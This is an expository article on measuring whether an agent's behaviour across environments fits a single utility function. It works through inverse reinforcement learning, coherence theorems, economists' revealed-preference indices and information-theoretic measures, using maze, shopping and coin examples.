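# Measuring whether an agent's behaviour in different environments serves one utility function

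## What does it mean for behaviour in different environments to serve one utility function?

Coherence across contexts is the degree to which a single utility function can explain what an agent does in several different environments. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. AI safety researchers care about coherence because, as Xu and Rivera argue in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), an AI system can pursue an unintended goal only if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way.

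Suppose an experimenter puts a robot in three mazes, one after another. Each maze holds a red balloon and a blue balloon, and a run ends when the robot touches either. In the first maze, red is to the left of the start and blue is to the right. In the second, they are swapped. In the third, blue is straight ahead and red is behind a wall, so the robot has to take a detour to reach it. The robot touches red every time. A preference for red explains all three runs, even though the robot took a different route in each. The first run alone would have been much weaker evidence of this preference, since a robot that always turns left would have reached the same balloon.

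### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment consists of a set of states $S$, the actions $A$ available in them, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a starting state $\hat{s}$. It contains no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as $\langle S, A, T, \hat{s} \rangle$. Each maze is an environment whose state is the robot's position. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. An environment plus a reward function makes a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

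A reward function is a utility function whose values are summed over time. Most models discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the total is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

Suppose touching red gives a reward of 1, touching blue gives 0.8, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. When both balloons are three steps away, red is worth 0.73 at the start and blue 0.58. If blue is two steps away and red five in the third maze, blue is worth 0.65 and red 0.59, so the optimal robot goes to blue. A robot that touches red in the first two mazes and blue in the third may therefore be serving one reward function throughout.

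### Any behaviour maximises something

We cannot test whether an agent is coherent just by looking for a utility function that its behaviour maximises, because one always exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against the idea that principles of rational choice force intelligent systems to be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) retells his argument using the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise argues that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

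*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that any policy, in any environment, is optimal for some reward function. In each state, the reward is 0 for every action that the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action that it never takes. No total can exceed 0, and the policy always earns exactly 0, so it is optimal. If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one.

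McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, show that requiring a policy to be uniquely optimal does not fix the test. They study agents that try to make a success event happen at least once, and prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some pairing of an environment with a goal. Uniqueness therefore separates deterministic policies from random ones, but a deterministic policy can be completely pointless. A given deterministic policy is also, in general, uniquely optimal for many such pairings. McGregor and his co-authors doubt that anyone can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents by looking for a task at which the behaviour is optimal.

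The trick depends on being free to choose what the utility function is about. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) compares two options. A traveller pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and 50 more to return to San Francisco. If utility attaches to the state of the world at a moment, and the traveller could have stayed put, this is incoherent because the traveller has paid 150 dollars to end up back at the start. If utility attaches to whole trajectories, meaning courses of events from beginning to end, no sequence of choices can be incoherent. The traveller, for example, may simply like going round in circles.

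Grace accepts the argument that coherence rules out no behaviour, but denies that this settles much, because coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely than other behaviour. Grace thinks it does, guessing that few starting points, and few processes of resolving inconsistent preferences, would lead to a creature whose goal is one exact sequence of twitches. On this view, the question becomes whether a reasonable utility function fits the behaviour, rather than whether any utility function does.

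### Restrictions that give the question content

The utility function has to be about outcomes, not the agent's own actions. This rules out the reward in the one-line proof, which the agent gets for acting as it does. Ngo describes the problems this restriction creates. Some sensible goals concern a stretch of history. A writer may want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from a snapshot of the world whether that had happened. The same state also never exactly recurs, since the traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Somebody has to decide which differences count, and for that reason Ngo concluded that formal coherence was a poor predictor of real behaviour. (In a note later added to the post, Ngo withdraws confidence in the two definitions, but not in the broad argument.) This is less of a problem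 for measurement, because an experimenter can fix the list of outcomes before looking at the behaviour, and the result then holds relative to that list.

The list must also include outcomes that can occur in more than one environment. If "red in the first maze" and "red in the second maze" count as separate outcomes, a utility function can assign high utility to one and low utility to the other, and the agent's behaviour in one maze no longer limits which behaviour in the other would serve the same function.

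We also have to exclude constant utility functions. A function that gives every outcome the same number makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function "trivial" if all the policies in question earn the same under it, which also covers some functions that are not constant. For example, a preference for red over blue is trivial in a maze where every path leads to a red balloon after the same number of steps, so a run in that maze is no evidence for or against that preference.

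Observing an agent in more environments makes it easier to detect behaviour that doesn't serve one utility function. Suppose that only the final balloon matters and that the utility function must rank red and blue differently. In a single maze, the agent can end with either balloon, and both endings fit some such function. Three mazes allow eight patterns of endings, but only two fit, red every time or blue every time. Ten mazes allow 1,024 patterns, and still only two fit. If constant functions are allowed, or the balloons can be relabelled separately in each maze, all 1,024 fit. Exact tests of consistency extend this kind of check to richer choices. More environments also help to identify the utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, if an agent is known to act optimally, observing it under all possible transition rules determines its rewards up to a harmless change, namely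 adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

Real environments seldom repeat two outcomes so neatly. If each maze held balloons in two new colours, some ranking of the colours would fit every run, however erratic. We then have to ask whether the fitting function is plausible. A prior over utility functions makes that question precise by assigning each function a probability before any behaviour is observed. The prior may favour functions with short descriptions. Xu and Rivera favour sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few places. In one experiment they generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and four actions each, computed optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, and the policies that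 scored as more goal-directed did so less. These are toy problems, but they show that a policy computed from a reward can differ visibly from an arbitrary one even when the reward is random.

Simplicity also partly resolves the problem of the twitching creature. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah by Ronny Fernandez, compares two programs that predict a twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the world and maximises a utility function chosen to favour those twitches. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the utility function is unnecessary for predicting the robot. Shah answered that the criterion is too broad, because for many people the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they need not fear that laptops will take over the world. This is a stronger objection to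 using the criterion to detect dangerous systems than to using it to measure coherence, although the measurement then depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

The restrictions so far apply only to the utility function, but we must also restrict how the agent's behaviour follows from it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between a reward function and a policy a planner. If any planner is allowed, any reward function can explain any policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward function is. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such a planner; Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these degenerate explanations are among the simplest. A measure of coherence must therefore fix the planner in advance, usually as perfect maximisation or as maximisation with random mistakes.

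Behaviour cannot confirm that assumption. A robot that prefers red and plans perfectly moves exactly like a robot that prefers blue and always picks the worst option by its own preferences, and testing them in more mazes will not distinguish them. This is a serious problem for identifying which utility function an agent has, but a milder one for finding out whether it has a single utility function, because each explanation assigns the robot one function across all mazes.

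### Competence, good goals and habits

Coherence is different from skill, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot that heads for the red balloon in every maze, but bumps into walls and often runs out of battery, has one utility function and little competence. Another robot might take the shortest path to the red balloon in one maze and to the blue balloon in the next, with both balloons equally far away each time. It navigates perfectly, but no utility function that prefers one balloon to the other explains both choices. A measure that assumes perfect planning will count the first robot's mistakes as incoherence.

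Coherence does not depend on whether the goal is good. For example, a robot that finds and smashes the most fragile object in every room is as coherent as one that finds and dusts it.

Behaviour can also be regular because of habit, as with the robot that turns left in every maze and so reaches red in the first and blue in the second. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a method for telling habits from goals and tests it in a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses its next move by a direct rule from what it faces and what it did last, such as moving along walls. An "agent" is a system that one describes by the balloon it is trying to reach. The method gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them by how well they predict the observed moves. The grid allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic device rules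 and only four goals, so a goal that predicts the path well is a much shorter description of it. Some systems are borderline. "Start heating when the temperature falls below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" describe a thermostat about equally briefly.

Outward behaviour can also hide a conflict. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer who sees only the parked cars cannot tell which couple is which, though Grace expects the quarrelling couple to drive off eventually. New circumstances might expose the difference sooner, which is another reason to observe an agent in several environments.

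### Shared information, with coins

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a robot that touches red in nine mazes out of ten and one that touches it in five. Information theory provides units for measuring partial agreement, and we can explain them using only coins.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is how many bits learning one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, write it as

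$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair taken together. Flip one fair coin and write the result on two cards. Each card has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, since whoever has read one card knows the other. The cards therefore share $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. Had each card recorded its own flip, the pair would have had 2 bits of entropy and the cards would have shared none. A clerk who miscopies the second card one time in ten leaves about 0.53 bits in common.

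Total correlation, which Watanabe introduced, extends the idea to more variables. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as the amount by which treating the variables separately overstates the uncertainty about them together. Three cards that record the same flip have a total correlation of $3 - 1 = 2$ bits. Adding the cards one at a time gives the same total, because the second shares 1 bit with the first and the third shares 1 bit with the first two.

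Looking only at pairs of variables can miss a dependence entirely. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) compares the three copies with a system of two independent fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of these variables share 0 bits of information, but together they determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the total correlation is 1 bit.

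Three coins that always land heads agree perfectly, but their total correlation is 0 because their outcomes are certain. The total correlation between a robot's choices in different mazes is also 0 if everyone already knows that it prefers red. Another observer might think the robot is equally likely to prefer red or blue, and assume that its preference stays fixed. For that observer, the robot's final choices in three mazes with equidistant red and blue balloons are like three copies of the same fair coin flip.

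## How can one test whether a single utility function fits all the behaviour?

The strictest test gives a yes-or-no answer. For each environment, we find the set of all reward functions under which the agent's policy is optimal, then check whether the sets share a non-constant function. Finding each set is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the field in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and solved this problem for agents whose whole policy is known.

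### One environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state Ng and Russell's result as follows. A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward function $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_a$ is a table whose row for a state $s$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for the actions the policy picks, so its rows may come from different actions. $I$ is the identity matrix, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the inequality must hold in every state.

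The matrix $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so multiplying it by $R$ gives a vector $V$ of the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy forever. $P_\pi V$ is the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and $P_a V$ is the expected value if it takes action $a$ once and then returns to the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent can't gain by deviating from the policy once. This makes the policy optimal, because if a better policy existed, changing the action in some single state would already be an improvement.

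Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, $a$ and $b$. In either room, lever 1 takes it to room $a$ and lever 2 takes it to room $b$. The robot always pulls lever 1. Under this policy, $V_a = R_a/(1-\gamma)$ and $V_b = R_b + \gamma V_a$, so $V_a - V_b = R_a - R_b$ for any discount factor $\gamma$. The policy is optimal when $V_a \ge V_b$, which is equivalent to $R_a \ge R_b$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each reward function is a point $(R_a, R_b)$ in a square, and the policy is optimal for every point on or below the diagonal $R_a = R_b$.

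The same geometry holds with more states. Each inequality is linear in $R$, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. An environment with ten states and four actions gives 30 inequalities, one for each action that the policy does not take in each state. The reward functions that satisfy all 30 and stay within an upper and a lower limit form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Because it is convex, any weighted average of two reward functions that make the policy optimal also makes it optimal. Amin and Singh write this polytope as $K(E, \pi)$, where $E$ is the environment.

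### Several environments

One reward function explains the agent's behaviour in all the environments if it lies in every polytope, that is, in the intersection

$$K(E_1, \pi_1) \cap K(E_2, \pi_2) \cap \dots \cap K(E_n, \pi_n)$$

The intersection is never empty, because it always contains the constant functions. What matters is whether it contains anything else.

Suppose an experimenter rewires the levers so that lever 1 now leads to room $b$. If the robot still always pulls lever 1, a reward function explains its behaviour in the second environment only if $R_b \ge R_a$. The reward functions that explain its behaviour in each environment fill half of the square, but the two halves overlap only on the diagonal, where $R_a = R_b$, so no non-constant reward function explains its behaviour in both environments. A robot that switches to lever 2 after the rewiring passes the test, because a preference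 for room $a$ explains its behaviour in both environments.

With more states, we can do the check by linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. We pick one state and find the largest and smallest differences between each other state's reward and the first state's reward within the intersection. If all these differences are zero, only constant functions remain. For ten states, this takes 18 linear programs.

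A reward function can pass this check merely by giving a different number to a room that no lever leads to, which explains none of the agent's choices. To rule this out, we can maximise the sum of the left-hand sides of all the inequalities over the functions in the intersection. If the maximum is zero, every one of these functions makes all the available actions equally good in every state of every environment. If it is positive, at least one function makes at least one of the agent's choices better than an available alternative. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Ng and Russell maximised a similar quantity, the gap between the best action and the next best, to help choose among the many reward functions that fit a policy.

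The test assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's whole policy, but often the experimenter has only watched the agent take one path and doesn't know what it would have done elsewhere. In that case, Amin and Singh count a reward function as consistent if some way of filling in the missing choices makes the whole policy optimal. The consistent reward functions form a union of polytopes, one for each way of filling in the missing choices, which makes the test easier to pass but harder to compute.

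### A contradiction among three choices

The lever-pulling robot contradicts itself across two environments. Some contradictions only appear across three. Suppose an agent picks $a$ over $b$ in one environment, $b$ over $c$ in a second, and $c$ over $a$ in a third, and that the two options are always equally easy to reach. A utility function $U$ that explains all three choices has to satisfy

$$U(a) \ge U(b), \qquad U(b) \ge U(c), \qquad U(c) \ge U(a)$$

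A utility function can explain any two of the three choices. For example, an agent that ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third would make the first two. But all three inequalities hold only if $U(a) = U(b) = U(c)$, so only indifference explains all three choices. The possible utility functions fill a cube. The first two choices narrow the cube to a wedge, and the third narrows the wedge to the diagonal line where all three utilities are equal. Comparing environments two at a time would never reveal that only indifference fits all three.

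### Goals in the distant future

Ng and Russell's test allows rewards at every step, so an agent can pass it by collecting small rewards along the way. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter test for long-range goals in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). It uses a value function, which assigns to each state the best result that the agent can still achieve from there. In a deterministic environment without discounting, value functions normally satisfy

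$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + V(s') \right]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. If we may choose the payoffs freely, we can make any policy fit. Wentworth sets them to zero until the end. A state is then worth exactly as much as the best state that the agent can reach from it in one step, and one checks whether any such value function fits the policy.

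Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B when it could have stayed at A, and then moves back to A when it could have stayed at B. The first move implies that B is worth at least as much as A, and the second implies that A is worth at least as much as B. If the agent would choose at random between equally good options, making each move reliably implies a strict preference, so the two moves contradict each other. If it can break ties in any way, the moves imply that A and B have equal value, though a third state, C, could still have a different value.

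Wentworth's test can disagree with Ng and Russell's. In the earlier example, the robot touches the red balloon in two mazes and the blue balloon in a third, where blue is closer. With discounting, one reward function explains all three runs. Wentworth's test counts only the final balloon, not the length of the walk. If the robot had time to reach either balloon in every maze, its behaviour fits a single utility function only if that function values both balloons equally. Whether the robot is coherent therefore depends on whether we allow its utility to depend on time.

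*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth published in August 2024, gives an exact condition for when a policy is optimal only for a utility function that values all final states equally. The condition is that the policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states. The theorem applies when the current state and action fully determine the next state, the agent may base its action on the time as well as the state, and only the state at a final time has value. The simplest example is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal only if no other state is better, and the agent would stay in any state, so all states must have equal value.

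The proof works backwards from the final time. Suppose the agent could move to either X or Y from each of two states, and it picks X from one and Y from the other. This is optimal only if X and Y have the same value at that time, so the final state that the policy reaches from X must be worth as much as the one it reaches from Y. If the first final state is worth as much as the second, and the second as much as the third, then all three have the same value. If these equalities connect every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. If they leave two or more separate groups, we can rank the groups, and the policy is optimal for that ranking.

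This makes the theorem's condition for failure very hard to meet. An agent could contradict itself about 999 of 1,000 final states and still pass if it treated the remaining one consistently.

Wentworth says the theorem assumes no rewards before the end, no uncertainty, and an agent with no memory apart from the state. Random transitions would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as most real agents are. Exact optimality matters less, because the argument extends to policies within some $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value. An inconsistent choice between X and Y then implies that their values differ by at most about $\epsilon$, rather than being equal.

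A commenter on the post objected that the theorem assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove. Such theorems normally start from preferences and derive a utility function over outcomes, whereas this one takes the utility function as given. Wentworth replied that a system which strongly steers distant parts of the world must behave approximately as if it maximised a utility function over those parts. The objection matters much less for measurement than for predicting what advanced AI will be like, because in measurement we start with a class of utility functions and only want to know whether one of them fits.

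### From a verdict to a degree

An agent that slips once in a thousand environments can fail an exact test, just as a completely erratic agent can. Economists have the same problem with data on what people buy. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, warns that real choices almost always violate the exact conditions, so economists have developed measures of how far a set of choices is from satisfying them. In their standard setting, the environment corresponds to a budget and a list of prices, which determine what the shopper can get, and the outcome is the bundle of goods the shopper buys.

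A shopper who buys one bundle when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles of such preferences in which at least one rejected bundle was cheaper than the one bought instead. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy this condition if and only if they maximise some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good, which excludes constant functions.

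Afriat's theorem also has a version that resembles Ng and Russell's inequality. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, write it as

$$\phi_i - \phi_j + \lambda_i a_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

for every pair of purchases $i$ and $j$. Here $a_{ij}$ is the cost of bundle $j$ at the prices of purchase $i$, minus what the shopper actually spent on purchase $i$. The unknowns are $\phi_i$, the utility of bundle $i$, and $\lambda_i$, which converts money into utility. Any solution gives an explicit utility function that fits all the purchases.

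### Afriat's efficiency index

Afriat's index measures how much we have to shrink the shopper's budgets before the forbidden cycles disappear. At an efficiency level $e$ between 0 and 1, we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most $e$ times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest level below which no forbidden cycles remain. A score of 1 normally means the purchases are consistent.

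Dean gives an example with two shoppers, here called Carla and Dan. Each has 10 dollars to spend on apples and pears in each of two weeks. In the first week, apples and pears cost 2 dollars each. Carla buys 1 apple and 4 pears, although 3 apples and 1 pear would have cost only 8 dollars. In the second week, apples cost 3 dollars each and pears cost 1 dollar. She buys 3 apples and 1 pear, although her first bundle would have cost only 7 dollars. So in each week she turns down the bundle she buys in the other week.

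If we set $e$ at 0.79, only alternatives that cost 7.90 dollars or less count as rejected. The 8-dollar bundle no longer counts, so the cycle disappears. At 0.8 the bundle counts again, so Carla's index is 0.8. Dan buys 2 apples and 3 pears in the first week and the same bundle as Carla in the second. His first bundle would have cost 9 dollars at the second week's prices, so a smaller reduction breaks his cycle, and his index is 0.9.

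*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) explains what such scores mean. If the index is 0.95, some utility function rates every bundle the shopper bought at least as highly as any bundle that was more than about 5 per cent cheaper. If it is 0.9, then under some utility function the shopper could never have saved much more than 10 per cent on a purchase and been equally satisfied. But under any increasing, continuous utility function, the shopper could have saved about 10 per cent or more on at least one purchase without being less satisfied.

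Echenique (2021) argues in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that economists are wrong to describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of one's income, as they often do. In one example, a shopper scores 0.8 but could have bought the same two bundles for 35 per cent less by buying each bundle at the prices paid for the other. Echenique also argues that there is no natural threshold for a large violation. Hal Varian, an economist who worked on the index, suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because the number is familiar from statistical tests, and acknowledged that the choice had no real basis. Any threshold must also account for how well random choices would score in the same environments.

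### The Houtman-Maks index

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that a single utility function can explain. In the cycle of $a$, $b$ and $c$, dropping any one choice leaves two that are consistent, so the index is 2/3. If a robot touches the red balloon in nine mazes and the blue balloon in a tenth, with both balloons always equally far away, the index is 0.9.

When every choice is between two outcomes, the index cannot fall below 0.5. Each choice agrees with either a given strict ranking of the outcomes or its reverse, so one of the two rankings explains at least half of the choices. A robot that touches red in five mazes out of ten therefore has the worst possible score, even though 0.5 looks middling.

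Carla and Dan both score 0.5 on this index, since each has to drop one of two purchases. The Houtman-Maks index counts contradictions but ignores their cost, which Afriat's index uses to separate the two shoppers. In another of Echenique's examples, Afriat's index has the opposite problem. Alice and Bob each make ten purchases and have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice acts on one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Both have an Afriat index of 0.8, because their worst contradictions are equally costly and repeating them makes no difference. We can calculate their Houtman-Maks scores from the prices Echenique gives.

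| Shopper | Behaviour | Afriat | Houtman-Maks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Two purchases, costlier contradiction | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dan | Two purchases, cheaper contradiction | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alice | One of ten purchases follows other preferences | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bob | Five of ten purchases follow other preferences | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A violation is small under Afriat's index if the shopper passed up only slightly cheaper bundles, however often this happened, and small under the Houtman-Maks index if few choices are at fault, however costly they were. Dean notes that a single crazy choice can reduce Afriat's index to 0. The same mistake would leave the Houtman-Maks index at 0.99 if the other 99 of a hundred choices were consistent.

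The two indices also treat borderline cases differently. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index for this kind of shopping data can be both accurate and continuous. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to consistent data, and a continuous index's score never jumps when the data change slightly.

In their example, a shopper first buys 4 units of each of two goods at prices of 2 and 1, and then 2 units of the first good and 5 of the second at prices of 1 and 2. Both purchases cost 12. The second bundle would have cost 9 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 12 at the second prices. The two choices contradict each other, but the slightest reduction in the budgets removes the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 1. The Houtman-Maks index is 0.5. If the shopper had bought slightly less of the first good and more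 of the second in the first purchase, that bundle would have cost slightly more than 12 at the second prices. The data would then be consistent, and the Houtman-Maks index would be 1.

Violations with a perfect Afriat score are common. In a 2015 article on the use of Afriat's index in experiments, Murphy and Banerjee found that such violations were the majority in three of the four studies they reviewed.

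### Applying the indices to policies

The Houtman-Maks index applies directly to agents in different environments. It is the size of the largest set of environments whose polytopes share a non-constant reward function, divided by the total number of environments. Finding this set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He and Hu give an exact method that needs far fewer variables than earlier ones and also works for choices from finite lists of options.

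Afriat's index needs more adaptation, because a robot in a maze has no budget to shrink. A natural counterpart is to look for the utility function that minimises the agent's worst mistake, measured by the utility the agent gave up. We have to fix the range of utilities over the outcomes involved, say from 0 to 1, because otherwise we could make every mistake look tiny by making all the utilities nearly equal.

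In the cycle of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the utility function $U(a) = 0$, $U(b) = 0.5$ and $U(c) = 1$ makes the agent's worst mistake as small as possible for a function with that range. The agent gives up 0.5 when it picks $a$ over $b$ and 0.5 when it picks $b$ over $c$, while picking $c$ over $a$ is correct. The opposite ranking is better by the Houtman-Maks index because it fits two of the three choices, but it makes the third a mistake of size 1.

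A similar cycle through ten outcomes has a worst mistake of 1/9 and a Houtman-Maks index of 0.9. A longer cycle is therefore a smaller violation on both measures, although an exact test rejects every non-constant utility function over the outcomes in either cycle.

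## Why does a shared utility function make actions informative about one another?

Exact tests and efficiency indices compare an agent's choices with candidate utility functions, but we can also compare the choices with one another. An observer who has seen the robot touch the red balloon in two mazes will expect it to touch the red one in the third. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made the general claim in a short comment on an online forum that coherence implies mutual information between actions, so a coherent agent's actions cannot be independent. Kwa thought the point too minor for a full post, and nobody seems to have written a standard paper on it since. The claim does follow from the definitions of entropy and mutual information once we specify what the observer doesn't know.

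### Trades, antennas and a juggler

Kwa's simplest case is trade. If we have some prior over someone's utility function and see them give 3 apples for 2 bananas, we learn that they probably won't give 3 bananas for 2 apples.

Suppose each fruit has a fixed value to the trader, and an observer thinks a banana is equally likely to be worth half an apple, one apple or two apples. The trader will give 3 apples for 2 bananas only if a banana is worth at least 1.5 apples, which has probability 1/3. The probability that the trader will accept the reverse offer, giving 3 bananas for 2 apples, is also 1/3. If the trader accepts the first offer, the probability that they would accept the reverse offer falls to 0, and if they decline, it rises to 1/2. The mutual information between the two decisions is 0.25 bits.

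Kwa also considered an agent that takes many actions to push the same variables in the same direction, and compared these actions to a phased array, a group of small antennas timed so that their waves add up to one strong beam. The comparison comes from Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance*, posted on 16 May 2022, so Kwa's comment is probably later.

Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* gives an example of actions that are far apart. Some friends want to watch a particular film in the evening. One checks Netflix while another goes through a pile of DVDs, doesn't find the film, and then checks Netflix too. Neither knows what the other has seen, so they duplicate some work, but all their actions serve the same goal. An observer who doesn't know which film they want can find out from one friend's search and then predict what the other will search for.

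In Kwa's remaining case, a juggler's vision may or may not be reversed. Both arms have to correct for the reversal in related ways, so the movement of one arm is informative about that of the other. This is true even if the observer knows the juggler's utility function exactly, because the observer is still uncertain about what the juggler sees.

Wentworth had already given a formal account of decisions based on different observations, in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*. Let $X$ be the state of the world and $f_i(X)$ the part of it that decision $i$ can depend on. The system chooses a rule $A_i$ for each decision so as to maximise

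$$\sum_X P(X)\, u\big(A_1(f_1(X)), \dots, A_n(f_n(X)), X\big)$$

When choosing decision $i$ after observing $o$, the agent can ignore worlds that would have produced a different observation, because this choice has no effect in them. The best action therefore maximises expected utility given that $f_i(X) = o$. Each decision is based on its own information, but all of them maximise the expected value of the same $u$.

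In reply to a reader, Wentworth explained that this argument needs more than one decision because, with only one, we could replace the utility function over worlds with a function over observations and actions that predicts the same behaviour. The agent's behaviour would then not show that it cares about the world rather than about its own responses. With enough decisions, the full list of observations can contain more bits than the world, so a utility function over worlds becomes the more compact description. Wentworth also expected that some patterns of many decisions would fit no utility function over worlds, but had not yet found an example.

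### Preferences without a decision-maker

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, replied that Kwa's idea works even for a system that makes no decisions. Suppose an engineer works out the best route to the red balloon in each of a thousand mazes, prints the routes in a table, and builds a robot that only looks up the right row and follows it. The preference for red exists only in the table as a whole, where every route ends at a red balloon. Nesov compared finding it to reassembling a function from its input-output pairs.

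This is useful for measurement because we don't have to find a goal represented inside the system. However, we need to know what the system would do in many situations, most of which never occur.

Nesov also tried to extend the idea to an agent together with its immediate surroundings, such as a person and the tools they are using. If this larger agent has the same preferences about distant outcomes as the smaller one, we could infer them from its outward behaviour without looking inside the smaller agent. Nesov didn't know how to handle the dependence of the smaller agent's actions on what it knows. One suggestion was to use something like *The Telephone Theorem*, according to which information passed along a chain is eventually lost unless every later step preserves it almost perfectly. In the children's game of Telephone, for example, the length of the original message survives only if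 each player's message is as long as the one before. Nesov hoped that a similar result would filter out the agent's internal noise and leave only its responses to things an outsider could observe.

### A hidden common cause

We can now build a model of Kwa's claim for uncertainty about the utility function. Nature draws a utility function $U$ once from a prior, and the agent then acts in environments 1 to $n$. In environment $i$, it takes action $a_i$ with probability $p_i(a_i \mid U)$. These probabilities allow for mistakes, but we assume that a mistake in one environment doesn't make a mistake in another any more or less likely. For an observer who knows that $U = u$, the probability of a whole pattern of actions is a product:

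$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid u) = \prod_i p_i(a_i \mid u)$$

An observer who doesn't know $U$ has to average this product over the prior:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_u p(u) \prod_i p_i(a_i \mid u)$$

An average of products usually differs from the product of the averages. So the actions are independent for an observer who knows the utility function, but usually dependent for one who doesn't.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to prefer red or blue and touches its preferred balloon 90 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that it prefers red expects red with probability 0.9 in each maze, whatever happened in the others. An observer who doesn't know its preference starts at 0.5. For this observer, the probability of red in both of two mazes is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$, rather than the 0.25 for two independent coin flips. After seeing red in the first maze, the observer expects red in the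 second with probability 0.82. The two actions share 0.32 bits of information because both depend on the robot's preference, even though neither affects the other.

### How much two actions can share

In this model, an action can't reveal more about another action than it reveals about the utility function:

$$I(A_1; A_2) \le I(A_1; U)$$

To prove this, we split the information that $A_1$ shares with $U$ and $A_2$ together in two ways:

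$$I(A_1; U, A_2) = I(A_1; U) + I(A_1; A_2 \mid U)$$
$$I(A_1; U, A_2) = I(A_1; A_2) + I(A_1; U \mid A_2)$$

Here $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is the information that $X$ and $Y$ share, on average, once we know $Z$. The actions are independent given $U$, so $I(A_1; A_2 \mid U) = 0$. Setting the two lines equal gives

$$I(A_1; A_2) = I(A_1; U) - I(A_1; U \mid A_2)$$

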